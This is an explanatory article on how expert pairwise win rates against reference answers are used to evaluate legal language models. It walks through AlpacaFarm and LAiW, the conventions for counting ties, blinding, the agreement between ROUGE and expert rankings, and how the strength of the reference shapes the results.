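# Expert win rates against reference answers in the evaluation of legal language models

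## What is an expert win rate against a reference answer?

An expert win rate measures how well a language model handles open-ended legal work. Evaluators give the model a set of legal questions and pair each of its answers with a reference answer, such as the reasoning a court gave in the case or a reply that a lawyer or law professor wrote. A person with legal training reads both and decides which is better. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the model wins.

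The measure exists because much legal writing has no answer key. Some legal questions have a single right answer, such as whether a statute exists or what a court held, and a computer can mark those. But if a client asks whether she can get out of her lease, two competent lawyers will answer in different words, with different emphasis, and sometimes with different conclusions. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* that two opposing answers in law can both be of high quality if each shows the reasoning that the discipline values. An exact-match test, which accepts an answer only when it is identical to the key, would fail at least one of them and probably both.

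Word-overlap scores are less strict. The best known is ROUGE, a family of measures researchers first devised to check automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both, even if other words come between them. Dividing by the length of the texts turns each count into a number between 0 and 1. *LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for Chinese legal language models, scored free-text answers by averaging the three numbers and multiplying by 100.

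Suppose the reference is "The buyer may cancel the contract". The answer "The buyer may not cancel the contract" has the opposite legal meaning but scores about 86 on this scale, if precision and recall carry equal weight. "The purchaser is entitled to terminate the agreement" gives the same rule as the reference but scores about 19, because the only word the two sentences share is "the". Short sentences exaggerate the effect, and Dai and colleagues found that ROUGE ranked whole models in roughly the same order as their legal experts did. But the score is nearly useless to a lawyer judging a single answer, because a word like "not" can reverse the rule and still leave the score high.

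Someone has to read the answers. The reader can score each answer alone, often with a rubric, which is a list of specific points that each earn marks. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks, graders use a rubric and divide the total marks an answer earns by the marks available. A reader can also compare two answers and pick the better one, or rank a larger number from best to worst. Ranking six answers gives the results of all fifteen pairwise comparisons at once, but the reader has to keep six long legal texts in mind. Researchers who want a ranking therefore often collect pairwise verdicts and compute the order with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the verdicts into one strength score per competitor.

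In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call rubric scoring and pairwise preference the two dominant methods of benchmarking, and criticize evaluators for rarely justifying their choice between them. With pairwise preference, the judge doesn't have to decide what seven out of ten means for a legal memo. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, argues that a preference alone ranks an answer among others but provides no reasons, no feedback and no grade that stays the same when the set of answers changes.

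### The definition

Take N questions. For question number i, a judge reads the model's answer and the reference answer, and the evaluator records z_i = 1 if the judge prefers the model's answer and z_i = 0 if the judge prefers the reference. The win rate is then

W = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N) / N.

When there are several judges, the evaluator averages all their verdicts. If there were no ties, a rate of 50% means the judges favoured the model's answer and the reference answer equally often.

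A model can have a W of 70% even if fewer than 70% of its answers are correct, because a judge can prefer the less bad of two wrong answers. A narrow win also counts as much as a decisive one. W depends on the reference answers too, so the same model would have a different win rate against better or worse references.

The number of questions limits how small a difference between two models W can detect. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate an endless supply of similar questions would give, is roughly the square root of W(1 − W)/N. Near W = 50%, it is about 1.8 percentage points for 805 questions and about 7 points for 50 questions, the number Dai and colleagues gave their experts for each task.

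### AlpacaFarm's protocol

The legal version of the method descends from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project unrelated to law that aimed to make one kind of training research cheaper. Developers often improve a chat model by paying people to compare pairs of its outputs and then training it towards the outputs that people prefer. The group, mostly at Stanford, built a simulator in which other language models replace the paid workers. To test whether the training helped, they used pairwise evaluation against a fixed opponent, which was already common.

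The researchers first assembled 805 everyday requests from five public test sets, such as discussing the causes of the Great Depression, improving the user's handwriting, and suggesting toys for imaginative play. They mixed the five sets to resemble what real users had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model, because privacy rules kept them from releasing those requests. When they also ran the simulated test on 200 of the real requests, the models' win rates correlated closely with those on the 805 (r² = 0.97).

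The researchers then compared every model's answers with those of Davinci003, a text model that OpenAI offered at the time. Using the same reference model throughout let them compare win rates across models. They chose Davinci003 because other researchers had studied it well and because it performed about as well as the models they were training. Similar performance matters because every decent model wins nearly all its comparisons against a very weak one, so the win rate no longer distinguishes between them.

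The researchers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where crowdworkers do small tasks online for pay. Thirty-four workers took a qualification test of 25 comparisons for which a majority of the paper's five student authors had already agreed on an answer. The researchers kept the 16 workers who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. This screened out careless workers, but it must also have favoured workers who shared the authors' taste.

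The crowdworkers saw an instruction and two responses. Under the guidelines, they were to consider whether each response was helpful, natural in its language and factually accurate, and which one they liked better, and then decide by their own judgement. They could mark either response as "better" or "slightly better", but could not choose a tie. Workers chose a "slightly better" option in about 18% of cases, and the researchers counted these as plain wins and losses. Judging one model on all 805 instructions cost $242.

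Dubois and colleagues wrote 13 simulated judges to do the same job, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. They worded the prompts differently so that the judges would disagree with one another somewhat as people do. They also shuffled the order of the two responses each time, because the models tended to favour the first. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the simulated judges and $300 with crowdworkers.

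With human judges, GPT-4 won 69.8% of its comparisons with Davinci003 and ChatGPT won 52.9%. LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model not trained to follow instructions, won 6.5%. The simulated judges gave the two OpenAI chat models higher win rates, at 79.0% and 61.4%. Dubois and colleagues observed that simulated judges favour text from the model that powers them, which may explain part of the gap. The GPT-4 and ChatGPT figures are for versions from March 2023, which later models have long since overtaken, but the evaluation design has lasted.

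The agreement figures have aged better because they concern the judges. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, one crowdworker's verdict matched the majority verdict of three others on the same pair 66% of the time, where coin-tossing would give 50%. The pool of simulated judges matched the human majority 65% of the time, so by this test it was about as good a judge as one more crowdworker. Neither figure is high, especially since the crowdworkers had passed a test of agreement with the researchers. Yet when the researchers ranked whole systems by win rate, the simulated and human pipelines produced nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order).

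Averaging 805 verdicts into a win rate largely cancels the errors in single verdicts, as long as those errors point in different directions, but it does not cancel a preference that most judges share. These crowdworkers had at least one such preference, since they favored the longer of two responses 62% of the time.

### From chat models to legal answers

Dai and colleagues added a round of human judging to LAiW later in 2023. They cited AlpacaFarm as the basis for their method and calculated the win rate in the same way, but they changed both the answers used for comparison and the judges.

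In AlpacaFarm, the reference answers came from another model, Davinci003. They were chosen for convenience, not because anyone thought they were especially good, and anyone who wanted to add an instruction to the test could generate a Davinci003 answer to it at once. That design is still widely used for general models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), for instance, reports a test of 12 systems against one fixed baseline, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. A legal reference answer, by contrast, is one that a court, a lawyer or a professor has already produced, or that somebody must write, and its quality can vary between questions because different people write the answers. This takes more work, but it gives evaluators a number that lawyers can relate to their own work. Few lawyers care whether a model beats Davinci003, but many would like to know how its reasoning compares with a judge's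 or a colleague's.

These legal evaluations use experts instead of crowdworkers because a crowdworker can tell which of two replies gives more useful advice on handwriting, but cannot be expected to notice that an answer cites the wrong article of the criminal code. Dai and colleagues used three graduate students of criminal law, Salinas and colleagues recruited sixteen American professors who teach contracts, and Yang and colleagues recruited practising attorneys. "Expert" covers all of these people, but a win rate from three graduate students is a different kind of evidence from one produced by sixteen professors.

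Judges were also asked different questions. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose according to their own preferences. Dai and colleagues asked which response was more satisfactory, based on several named criteria such as completeness and accuracy. Salinas and colleagues asked professors which of two answers they would rather give to a student. A professor might think one answer more learned but still give a first-year student the other, so readers need to know the exact question behind any win rate.

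### Ties

Two legal answers are often about equally good, so evaluators have to decide how to count ties. Suppose an expert compares a model with the reference on 100 questions and reports 45 wins for the model, 20 ties and 35 losses. If ties count as losses, the win rate is 45%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 55%. If the evaluator drops the ties and divides 45 by the remaining 80 comparisons, it is 56%. Some evaluators count ties as wins, which gives 65%. The table compares these results with those for an evenly matched pair.

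| Treatment of ties | Calculation | 45 wins, 20 ties, 35 losses | 40 wins, 20 ties, 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | wins ÷ all comparisons | 45% | 40% |
| Count as half a win | (wins + half of ties) ÷ all comparisons | 55% | 50% |
| Dropped | wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 56% | 50% |
| Count as wins | (wins + ties) ÷ all comparisons | 65% | 60% |

A 50% win rate indicates equality with the reference only when ties count as half a win or are excluded (last column). An evenly matched model scores below 50% if ties count as losses and above 50% if they count as wins.

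Dai and colleagues used the strictest rule. Their experts marked an output 1 if it was better than the reference and 0 if it was tied or worse. A LAiW win rate somewhat below 50% can therefore occur even when experts preferred the model more often than the reference, as in the example above. Nobody can recompute the figures under another rule, because ties and losses are both coded as 0.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations, uses the opposite convention and counts ties as wins. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's. The headline figure for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, was 47.6% including ties, so the professionals must have preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of cases. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks with a language model as the judge, also codes a win or a tie as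 1. Because the conventions differ, GDPval and LAiW percentages would not be comparable even if the tasks were the same. Evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing wins, ties and losses separately.

### Forced choice

Another way to deal with ties is to forbid them with a forced choice, in which the judge must pick one answer. AlpacaFarm's four-option form and the law professors' study both used forced choices. Salinas and colleagues left out a tie option to get more information from each judgement, and told professors who found two answers equivalent to report whatever slight preference they had.

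The reasoning is sound when judges have faint preferences that they would otherwise record as ties. When they have no preference, a forced choice only hides the tie. In the example with 20 ties, an expert who decided them by coin toss would give the model about 10 more wins, for a rate near 55%, the same as under the half-win rule. An expert who decided them by some irrelevant habit, such as choosing the longer answer or the one on the left, could push the rate anywhere between 45% and 65%. AlpacaFarm's "slightly better" options were a simple safeguard because they let the researchers see how many verdicts were close calls before merging them with the rest.

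### Blinding

Judges who know which answer came from a machine may mark it down, or up, for that reason alone. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found such a bias among lawyers and law students, who were shown legal documents labeled as written by a human or an AI. They consistently rated the documents with the human label higher for correctness, the quality one would expect to depend least on taste. Evaluators therefore try to blind their judges by hiding who or what wrote each answer.

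In the law professors' study, Salinas and colleagues blinded the answers carefully. They removed names, evened out typography and formatting, and randomized which answer went on the left. No professor judged his or her own answer. The researchers left in the encouraging remarks that chatbots are known for, such as praise for a good question, reasoning that the professors' own answers often contained them too.

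Dai and colleagues used a simpler method, putting the models' outputs into a spreadsheet and shuffling the order of the models in every row so that the experts could not learn which column belonged to which model. This guards against bias between models, but their account of the procedure does not mention disguising the reference answer. Disguising it matters most for a win rate against a reference, because an expert who recognises a court's reasoning may defer to it.

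Even thorough blinding can fail, because models have recognisable habits. *GDPval* removed model names from the files but did not alter style or content, and it concedes that its professionals may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would hide these habits, but it would also change what is being tested, since a lawyer's choice of words is part of the quality of the answer.

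## How was the method first applied to law, and what did it find?

Chinese universities and companies released many language models for legal work in 2023. Some advised the public, while others drafted documents or assisted courts, so they were hard to compare. Dai and colleagues built LAiW to test them all on the same tasks, partly because court officials wanted to know how far they could rely on such models. An earlier Chinese framework had used GPT-3.5 to score free-text answers. Dai and colleagues criticized this because it was unclear whether human judges would have given similar scores.

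Dai and colleagues posted a first report on LAiW in October 2023 and a much longer version in February 2024, and they published the benchmark at the COLING conference in 2025. The first report scored eight models automatically on four simple tasks, with no human judging. ChatGPT was well ahead, and LaWGPT, a legal model, did worse than the general model it was built on. The win rates and single-task scores below are from the February 2024 version. The overall scores are from the leaderboard on the project's web page.

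### Why the researchers turned to experts

The full benchmark has 14 tasks at three levels. The five at the lowest level mostly involve finding information, such as choosing which of three articles of the criminal code fits a set of facts. The six at the middle level require a conclusion, such as the charge, the range of the prison term or the answer to a question from the national judicial examination. The three at the top level are writing a court's reasoning, answering questions about a judgment, and advising a member of the public.

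This order follows the legal syllogism, in which a court states a rule, states the facts, and draws a conclusion. For example, the law punishes anyone who steals property, the defendant stole a set of batteries, so the defendant is guilty of theft. A model that cannot pick out the right rule or the important facts should not be able to write good legal reasoning, which depends on both.

Dai and colleagues published a leaderboard of 18 models. GPT-4's scores fell as the tasks got harder, from 80.9 at the lowest level to 69.3 and then 58.7. However, six of the seven legal models got their best scores at the highest level. Lawyer-LLaMA, for instance, scored 30.9 at the lowest level, 6.4 at the middle one and 50.5 at the highest. Dai and colleagues suspected that the legal models were good at producing text but lacked the legal logic it was supposed to express, so they asked people with legal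 training to read it.

Some of the pattern comes from the scoring, though. The benchmark uses ROUGE for free-text answers and mostly F1, a measure of classification accuracy, for the rest, and scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. The top level also includes an easy task, in which a model answers questions about a judgment by copying the right clause from a text it is given. Lawyer-LLaMA averaged 85.7 on this task, 34.0 on court reasoning and 31.8 on consultation. Without the copying task, its top-level score would drop from 50.5 to 32.9, only slightly above its score on the lowest level.

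The low scores on the simpler tasks are also ambiguous. To predict a charge, a model had to choose from three options and reply with a code, such as 69 for theft. Dai and colleagues recorded how often each model gave no usable answer. Lawyer-LLaMA gave none in 99% of cases. Fuzi-Mingcha, a legal model led by Shandong University, gave none in 74% of cases, but it was right about 77% of the time when it did answer. Unless it happened to answer only the easy cases, its main problem was following instructions rather than knowing the law. HanFei, another legal model, had a more serious problem, because it answered nearly every question but was right only 17% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers were therefore right to be suspicious of some models, but the automatic scores alone could not show which ones lacked legal logic.

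### The two tasks and the judges

Dai and colleagues chose two of the three top-level tasks for human judging, with 50 questions for each.

The first task was court reasoning. A Chinese judgment sets out the claims and the court's findings of fact, then applies the law to those facts in a passage headed "the court holds that". The researchers used first-instance criminal judgments from China Judgements Online, a public database, with ten for each of five charges: kidnapping, trafficking of women and children, fraud, robbery and extortion. LAiW's prompt for this task contains the claims and findings, with an instruction to write the court's passage. The passage from the real judgment was the reference answer.

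For the consultation task, the researchers drew 50 questions from the 916 in LAiW's automatic test. In one question from the benchmark, a driver was going straight ahead when a three-wheeler pulled out of a petrol station and hit the car, injuring someone. The driver asks who is more to blame and how to divide the responsibility. The researchers prompted the model to answer as if it were a lawyer. The reference answers were ChatGPT's rewordings of replies from an existing collection.

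The researchers tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and the four Chinese legal models with the highest top-level scores among the seven on the leaderboard. The legal models were small, with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The three judges were graduate students of criminal law, so their training suited the criminal judgments better than the consultation questions, which cover many areas of law. They also belonged to the research team and may have known what their colleagues expected to find. The team gave them three criteria for each task, including accuracy for court reasoning and fluency for consultation.

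The judges entered their verdicts in the spreadsheet of shuffled models. Three judges each assessed six models on 50 questions, which produced 900 verdicts per task.

The judges could probably tell which text was the reference, since it would otherwise be hard to mark an answer as better than the reference. The layout may also have affected their verdicts, because the answers to a question were all in one row and easy to compare with one another. A mediocre answer may have looked better beside five bad ones than it would have alone.

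### The win rates

The table gives the average win rate over the three judges, who often disagreed with one another.

| Model | Kind | Court reasoning | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 65% | 51% |
| HanFei | Legal | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | General | 38% | 85% |
| ChatGPT | General | 35% | 79% |
| LexiLaw | Legal | 31% | 24% |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | Legal | 30% | 51% |

These scores are now of historical interest, because all six models date from 2023 and much stronger ones have replaced them. The results still matter for anyone designing such a test, because the same judges, using the same method, put GPT-4 far ahead of Fuzi-Mingcha on one task and far behind it on the other.

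Small differences in the table mean little. Each percentage is based on 150 verdicts, but these cover only 50 questions, so they provide less information than verdicts on 150 different questions would. On court reasoning, LexiLaw had 47 wins and Lawyer-LLaMA 45, and two changed verdicts would have made them equal. GPT-4 had four more wins than ChatGPT on the same task. The gap between Fuzi-Mingcha and GPT-4 is much larger, at 27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points if we treat the sample as just 50 questions per model. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain this gap, although three other judges might have reached different verdicts.

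### Did court reasoning expose weak legal logic?

Dai and colleagues attributed the difference between the tasks to the skills each requires. Members of the public ask about common problems and want clear replies, so a model with good general language skills can do well, and the judges relied more on fluency there. A court's reasoning has to be complete and accurate in form, which depends on legal logic, so in the researchers' view weak legal logic hurts a model more on this task.

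Three of the six models fit this explanation. GPT-4's win rate was 47 points lower on court reasoning than on consultation, ChatGPT's was 44 lower and Lawyer-LLaMA's 21 lower. But the other three did better on court reasoning, LexiLaw by 7 points, Fuzi-Mingcha by 14 and HanFei by 27. If court reasoning is the harder test of legal logic, these three should have done worse on it too.

The two sets of reference answers might have differed in quality, since a judge wrote one and ChatGPT reworded the other. Stronger references would lower every model's win rate, which could explain some of GPT-4's drop but not easily HanFei's rise, because both models were compared with the same references on each task.

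The automatic tests are a bigger problem for the explanation. Dai and colleagues concluded from them that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had some legal logic and that the other models lacked it. GPT-4 predicted every charge correctly and chose the right article of the criminal code 99% of the time, while HanFei scored 17% on both tasks. Yet the judges preferred HanFei's reasoning to the court's in 59% of comparisons, and GPT-4's in only 38%. Either these simple tasks measure legal logic poorly, or the judges were rewarding something other than legal logic.

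There is some reason to doubt what the simple tasks show. The prompt for choosing an article included a summary of all three options, so the model only had to recognize the right one. The options covered traffic offences, theft and intentional injury, and the charge test covered theft, injury and drug offences. None of these is among the five charges in the human evaluation. To write a court's passage on kidnapping, a model has to recall the relevant article without help and cite it correctly. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese legal knowledge, found that most current models have difficulty reproducing the country's legal provisions faithfully. GPT-4 may have been able to apply the law on kidnapping but misquoted it. A judge would rightly mark that down, though the error would be in recall rather than logic.

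Familiarity with court documents probably better explains the success of Fuzi-Mingcha and HanFei. The Information Retrieval Lab at Shandong University describes Fuzi-Mingcha as a model that supports judgments in syllogistic form and was trained on a huge body of Chinese judicial text, then on further judicial examples. Its published training data, *fuzi mingcha v1 0 pretrain data* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), includes legal documents and statutes. HanFei's developers concentrated on legal writing. A model trained on thousands of judgments will have learned what normally follows "the court holds that", including the order of the points and the penalty at the end. LAiW's one-sentence prompt for the passage does not describe this form, so a general chat model has to guess it.

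LexiLaw and Fuzi-Mingcha started from the same 6-billion-parameter general model, but LexiLaw won 31% of its court-reasoning comparisons, while Fuzi-Mingcha won 65%. What Fuzi-Mingcha's developers added probably explains its success, since the starting model cannot. But training for a task did not guarantee doing well at it, as LexiLaw was built mainly for questions and consultation and came last on consultation.

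Some of the 50 test judgments may also have been in Fuzi-Mingcha's training data, since China Judgements Online is public and developers of legal models have an obvious reason to train on it. If so, the model may have partly memorized the court's own words, which would help it write a convincing passage. However, a close copy should have earned a tie, which counted as a loss.

Each judge gave only one overall verdict per answer, so the win rate cannot show whether a model that follows the form of legal reasoning also applies the right rule. Dai and colleagues could reply that form is part of legal logic, because a passage that states the rule, applies it to the facts and announces the penalty is better legal reasoning than one that discusses the case in general terms. A model that has learned this structure has learned something about law, but it can still use the wrong rule.

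The researchers could easily investigate GPT-4's lower win rate by showing it two or three real judgments before asking it to write its own passage. If its win rate rose to Fuzi-Mingcha's level, the model had mostly lacked a template. If it stayed near 38%, missing knowledge or weak reasoning would be the more likely cause. Until someone tries this, the results show that these judges preferred the court-style writing of two small legal models to GPT-4's, but not that GPT-4 was worse at legal reasoning.

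### Do the experts and ROUGE agree?

Dai and colleagues also checked their automatic scores against the human evaluation and concluded that the two agree. The table ranks the six models on each task by win rate and by ROUGE, with the ROUGE scores in brackets.

| Place | Court reasoning, experts | Court reasoning, ROUGE | Consultation, experts | Consultation, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuzi-Mingcha | HanFei (51.3) | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (47.5) |
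| 2 | HanFei | Fuzi-Mingcha (49.6) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 (42.7) |
| 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 (37.2) | Fuzi-Mingcha (tied) | Fuzi-Mingcha (34.1) |
| 4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT (35.6) | Lawyer-LLaMA (tied) | Lawyer-LLaMA (31.8) |
| 5 | LexiLaw | Lawyer-LLaMA (34.0) | HanFei | HanFei (27.4) |
| 6 | Lawyer-LLaMA | LexiLaw (25.9) | LexiLaw | LexiLaw (24.5) |

The expert and ROUGE rankings of the six models are nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 for court reasoning and 0.93 for consultation. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and only 12 of these would match the experts' court reasoning ranking at least as closely as the ROUGE ranking does, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rankings differ only in the order of neighbouring models with similar win rates.

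Still, six models are very few, and most of the agreement on court reasoning comes from both methods putting HanFei and Fuzi-Mingcha well above the rest. Baichuan2-Chat would have made a good test because it is a general-purpose Chinese model, yet its ROUGE score for court reasoning was 52.6, the highest of all 18 models. The researchers did not include it in the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the experts would have agreed with that score.

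The two court-reasoning tests also used different kinds of cases: the automatic test used 834 private lending disputes, which are civil matters about unpaid loans, while the experts read criminal judgments. This difference could support the claim, because a ranking that holds for both loan disputes and crimes such as kidnapping and fraud must reflect something general about the models. It could also weaken the claim, because nobody has compared ROUGE with the experts on the same court-reasoning answers. The researchers could have computed ROUGE for the 50 criminal cases and checked whether the answers that beat the reference scored higher than those that lost.

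The consultation comparison is closer because the experts' 50 questions came from the automatic test. In the one clear disagreement there, ChatGPT scored nearly five points higher than GPT-4 on ROUGE, but the experts gave GPT-4 eight more wins. A likely cause is that ChatGPT had reworded the reference answers, so its own answers probably shared the most words with them.

A similar effect could explain the agreement on court reasoning. ROUGE gives a high score to text that resembles what a court wrote. If the experts also preferred text that reads like a judgment, the two methods would produce the same ranking even if neither measured legal logic. Dai and colleagues brought in the experts because they suspected that automatic scores overstated the legal models' quality, but on court reasoning the experts also ranked HanFei and Fuzi-Mingcha highly. This agreement is good evidence that ROUGE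 identified the models lawyers would prefer, but weaker evidence that those models reasoned well.

The agreement also holds only for single tasks, not for the overall leaderboard. GPT-4 scored 69.6 overall on LAiW and Fuzi-Mingcha scored 40.6, so a court that picked a drafting assistant by overall score would have chosen GPT-4, even though the experts preferred Fuzi-Mingcha for that job. Later Chinese work has moved away from single reference answers. In *PLawBench*, models question a client, analyse a case and draft legal documents, and a model judge marks the results against a rubric that legal experts wrote for each item.

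## What does it mean to beat the reference answer?

In LAiW, experts preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's reasoning to the court's in 65% of comparisons. But the court had decided those cases, so its reasoning was in one sense correct by definition. Whether a model can beat a reference answer like this depends on how the evaluator uses that answer.

### Opponent or answer key

An evaluator can use a reference answer either as a competing answer or as an answer key. In the first case, the judge compares it with the model's answer without presuming that the reference is right, and either answer can win. An answer key defines what is right, so the judge checks how closely the model's answer agrees with it, and the model can at best match it.

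In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads only selected clauses of loan, partnership and purchase agreements answers questions as well as one that reads the full documents. They used a verified answer to each question as the answer key. They gave a model judge the question, the verified answer and both model answers, and told it to treat the verified answer as authoritative and pick the model answer closer to it, or declare a tie if both were equally right or equally wrong.

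With one method of selecting clauses, the judge declared a tie on 16 of the 18 questions about the documents and preferred the full-document answer on the other two. Hany and colleagues point out that a tie means only that the two answers agree equally well with the verified one, so both could still be wrong.

An answer key suits most of their questions. One asks for the new maturity date of a loan after a 2024 amendment, which states the date. But suppose the buyer of a faulty machine asks what she can do, in a legal system that lets her either cancel the contract or keep the machine and claim the cost of repairs. The reference answer is to cancel. Model A's answer is to keep the machine and claim the repairs, because her business would have to close without it. Model B's answer is to cancel, but it explains the reasons badly. A could well win a direct comparison with the reference, and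 B would probably lose one. But B scores higher than A if the reference is used as an answer key, because B reaches the same conclusion.

| | Reference as opponent | Reference as answer key |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Which answer is better | Which answer is closer to the reference |
| A sound answer that differs from the reference | Can win | Usually loses to one that agrees |
| An answer better than the reference | Wins | Gets no credit for being better |
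| A mistake in the reference | Makes it easier to beat | Penalizes models that get the point right |

Mistakes in a reference answer therefore do more harm when it serves as a key than when it serves as an opponent. In the study of transactional documents, the engineers drafted the verified answers with models from the same family as the one they were testing, and a lawyer then checked them. Writing a key this way takes little work, but a lawyer checking a plausible draft may overlook an omission that she would not have made herself.

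LAiW treats the court passages as both an answer key and an opponent. Dai and colleagues call them "gold answers", which suggests a key, but they let the experts mark a model's output as better than the gold answer. The 65% win rate makes sense only if the court's passage was an opponent. It means that three graduate students often found the model's text more satisfactory, not that the court decided those cases wrongly. A court writes for parties who already know the case, so its reasoning can be legally correct and still seem underdeveloped to an outsider.

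### Where LAiW's references came from

Real courts wrote the court passages, whereas the consultation references began as replies in CrimeKgAssistant, a public collection of legal questions and answers. ChatGPT then rephrased those replies to make them more detailed and better organised. Rephrasing alone cannot add detail, so ChatGPT must have supplied some of the content. Dai and colleagues also had to filter out replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "unable to answer accurately", which suggests that ChatGPT had sometimes tried to answer the question itself.

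GPT-4 won 85% of its consultation comparisons against reference answers that an older OpenAI model had rewritten. ChatGPT, which was also evaluated, won 79%. Dai and colleagues write that most models surpassed the "annotated answers", which a reader could easily take to mean answers written by lawyers.

ChatGPT's rewriting could have raised or lowered these win rates. If it made the replies clearer and more fluent, the references became harder to beat, and both models would have won more often against the originals. If it added legal mistakes or padding, the references became easier to beat. LexiLaw beat the references only 24% of the time, so they weren't hopeless, but this win rate doesn't show how they compare with a careful lawyer's reply.

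The effect could also differ between the two models. If ChatGPT's answers resembled the references it had reworded, the experts may have judged more of them equal to the references, and LAiW counted ties as losses. GPT-4 led by only eight wins out of 150, so a few such ties could explain its whole lead.

LAiW's data cannot settle any of this, because the experts never saw the original replies and their marks don't distinguish ties from losses. An evaluator could find out by asking experts to compare each original with its rewritten version, and then each model's answer with both.

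### How a stronger reference changes the win rate

The Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to estimate what a better reference would do to a win rate. It gives each competitor i a positive strength s_i and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Researchers often write s_i as e^(β_i) so that the score β_i can be any real number. In either form, the odds that i beats j (the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss) are s_i / s_j. Halving the reference's strength therefore changes the model's win rate as much as doubling the model's strength does.

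Suppose a model beats a weak reference in 85% of comparisons. Its odds of winning are 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67, so it is about 5.67 times as strong as the weak reference. Suppose a better reference beats the weak one 80% of the time. Its odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so it is four times as strong as the weak one. The model's odds against the better reference are then 5.67 / 4, or about 1.42, and its expected win rate is 1.42 / 2.42, or about 59%.

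The table applies the same calculation to LAiW's consultation results. The first column is hypothetical because nobody has measured how often a practising lawyer's replies would beat the LAiW references.

| How often the better reference beats LAiW's | GPT-4's expected win rate | ChatGPT's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally good) | 85% | 79% |
| 70% | 71% | 62% |
| 80% | 59% | 48% |
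| 90% | 39% | 29% |

If lawyers' replies beat the LAiW references 80% of the time, ChatGPT would do slightly worse than the lawyers, despite its published win rate of 79%. These figures are rough because the formula doesn't account for ties and assumes that each competitor is equally strong on every question, whereas real references might be excellent on divorce and poor on traffic accidents. But the calculation shows that a high win rate means little unless we know how good the references are.

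### When the model nearly always wins

A weak reference also makes good models hard to tell apart. Suppose an improvement raises a model's win rate from 50% to 62% against an equally good reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same improvement would raise its win rate against a much weaker reference from 95% to only about 97%. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 points at a 50% win rate and 3 points at 95%. This drop is too small to compensate, so the 12-point gain is 1.7 standard errors and the 2-point gain is only about 0.6.

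A question helps to rank two models only if one beats the reference and the other doesn't. If the models' wins are independent, the verdicts will differ on about 25 of 50 questions when each model wins half its comparisons, but on only about five when each wins 95%.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how the choice of fixed opponent affects model rankings on a general benchmark of 750 requests. They tried each of 22 models as the opponent, with five other models as judges, and checked how well the rankings matched the results of comparing every model with every other. The strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 requests, so two thirds of the comparisons gave no information about how those models ranked. Choosing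 the worst opponent instead of the best lowered the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, which was about as large as the effect of choosing a different judge.

They also calculated that if one model does better than another on 55% of the questions where their verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the models get the same verdict on many questions, the evaluator needs 1,012 to 1,372 questions in total. With LAiW's 50 questions per task, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference only if the better model won about three quarters of the questions where the verdicts differed.

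Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a mediocre opponent for ranking many models. But they make an exception if there is a natural baseline, an opponent that every model should be compared with anyway. In law, a competent professional's answer is an obvious candidate. Someone who wants to know whether a model can match a lawyer has to compare it with a lawyer, even if the best models win so often that the test no longer ranks them. An evaluator who also wants to rank the leading models could compare them directly with each other.

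### Can a better answer lose to a worse one?

The 59% calculation assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A sensible judge can break this rule when she has several criteria. LAiW's experts judged court reasoning on completeness, relevance and accuracy. Three answers might rank as follows on these criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
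|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Relevance | C | A | B |

A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If B is the reference, A wins and C loses, so A appears better than C, even though the same judge would choose C if she compared the two directly. A lawyer would probably give accuracy more weight than the other criteria, which makes such cycles less likely, but an instruction to weigh several criteria together doesn't rule them out.

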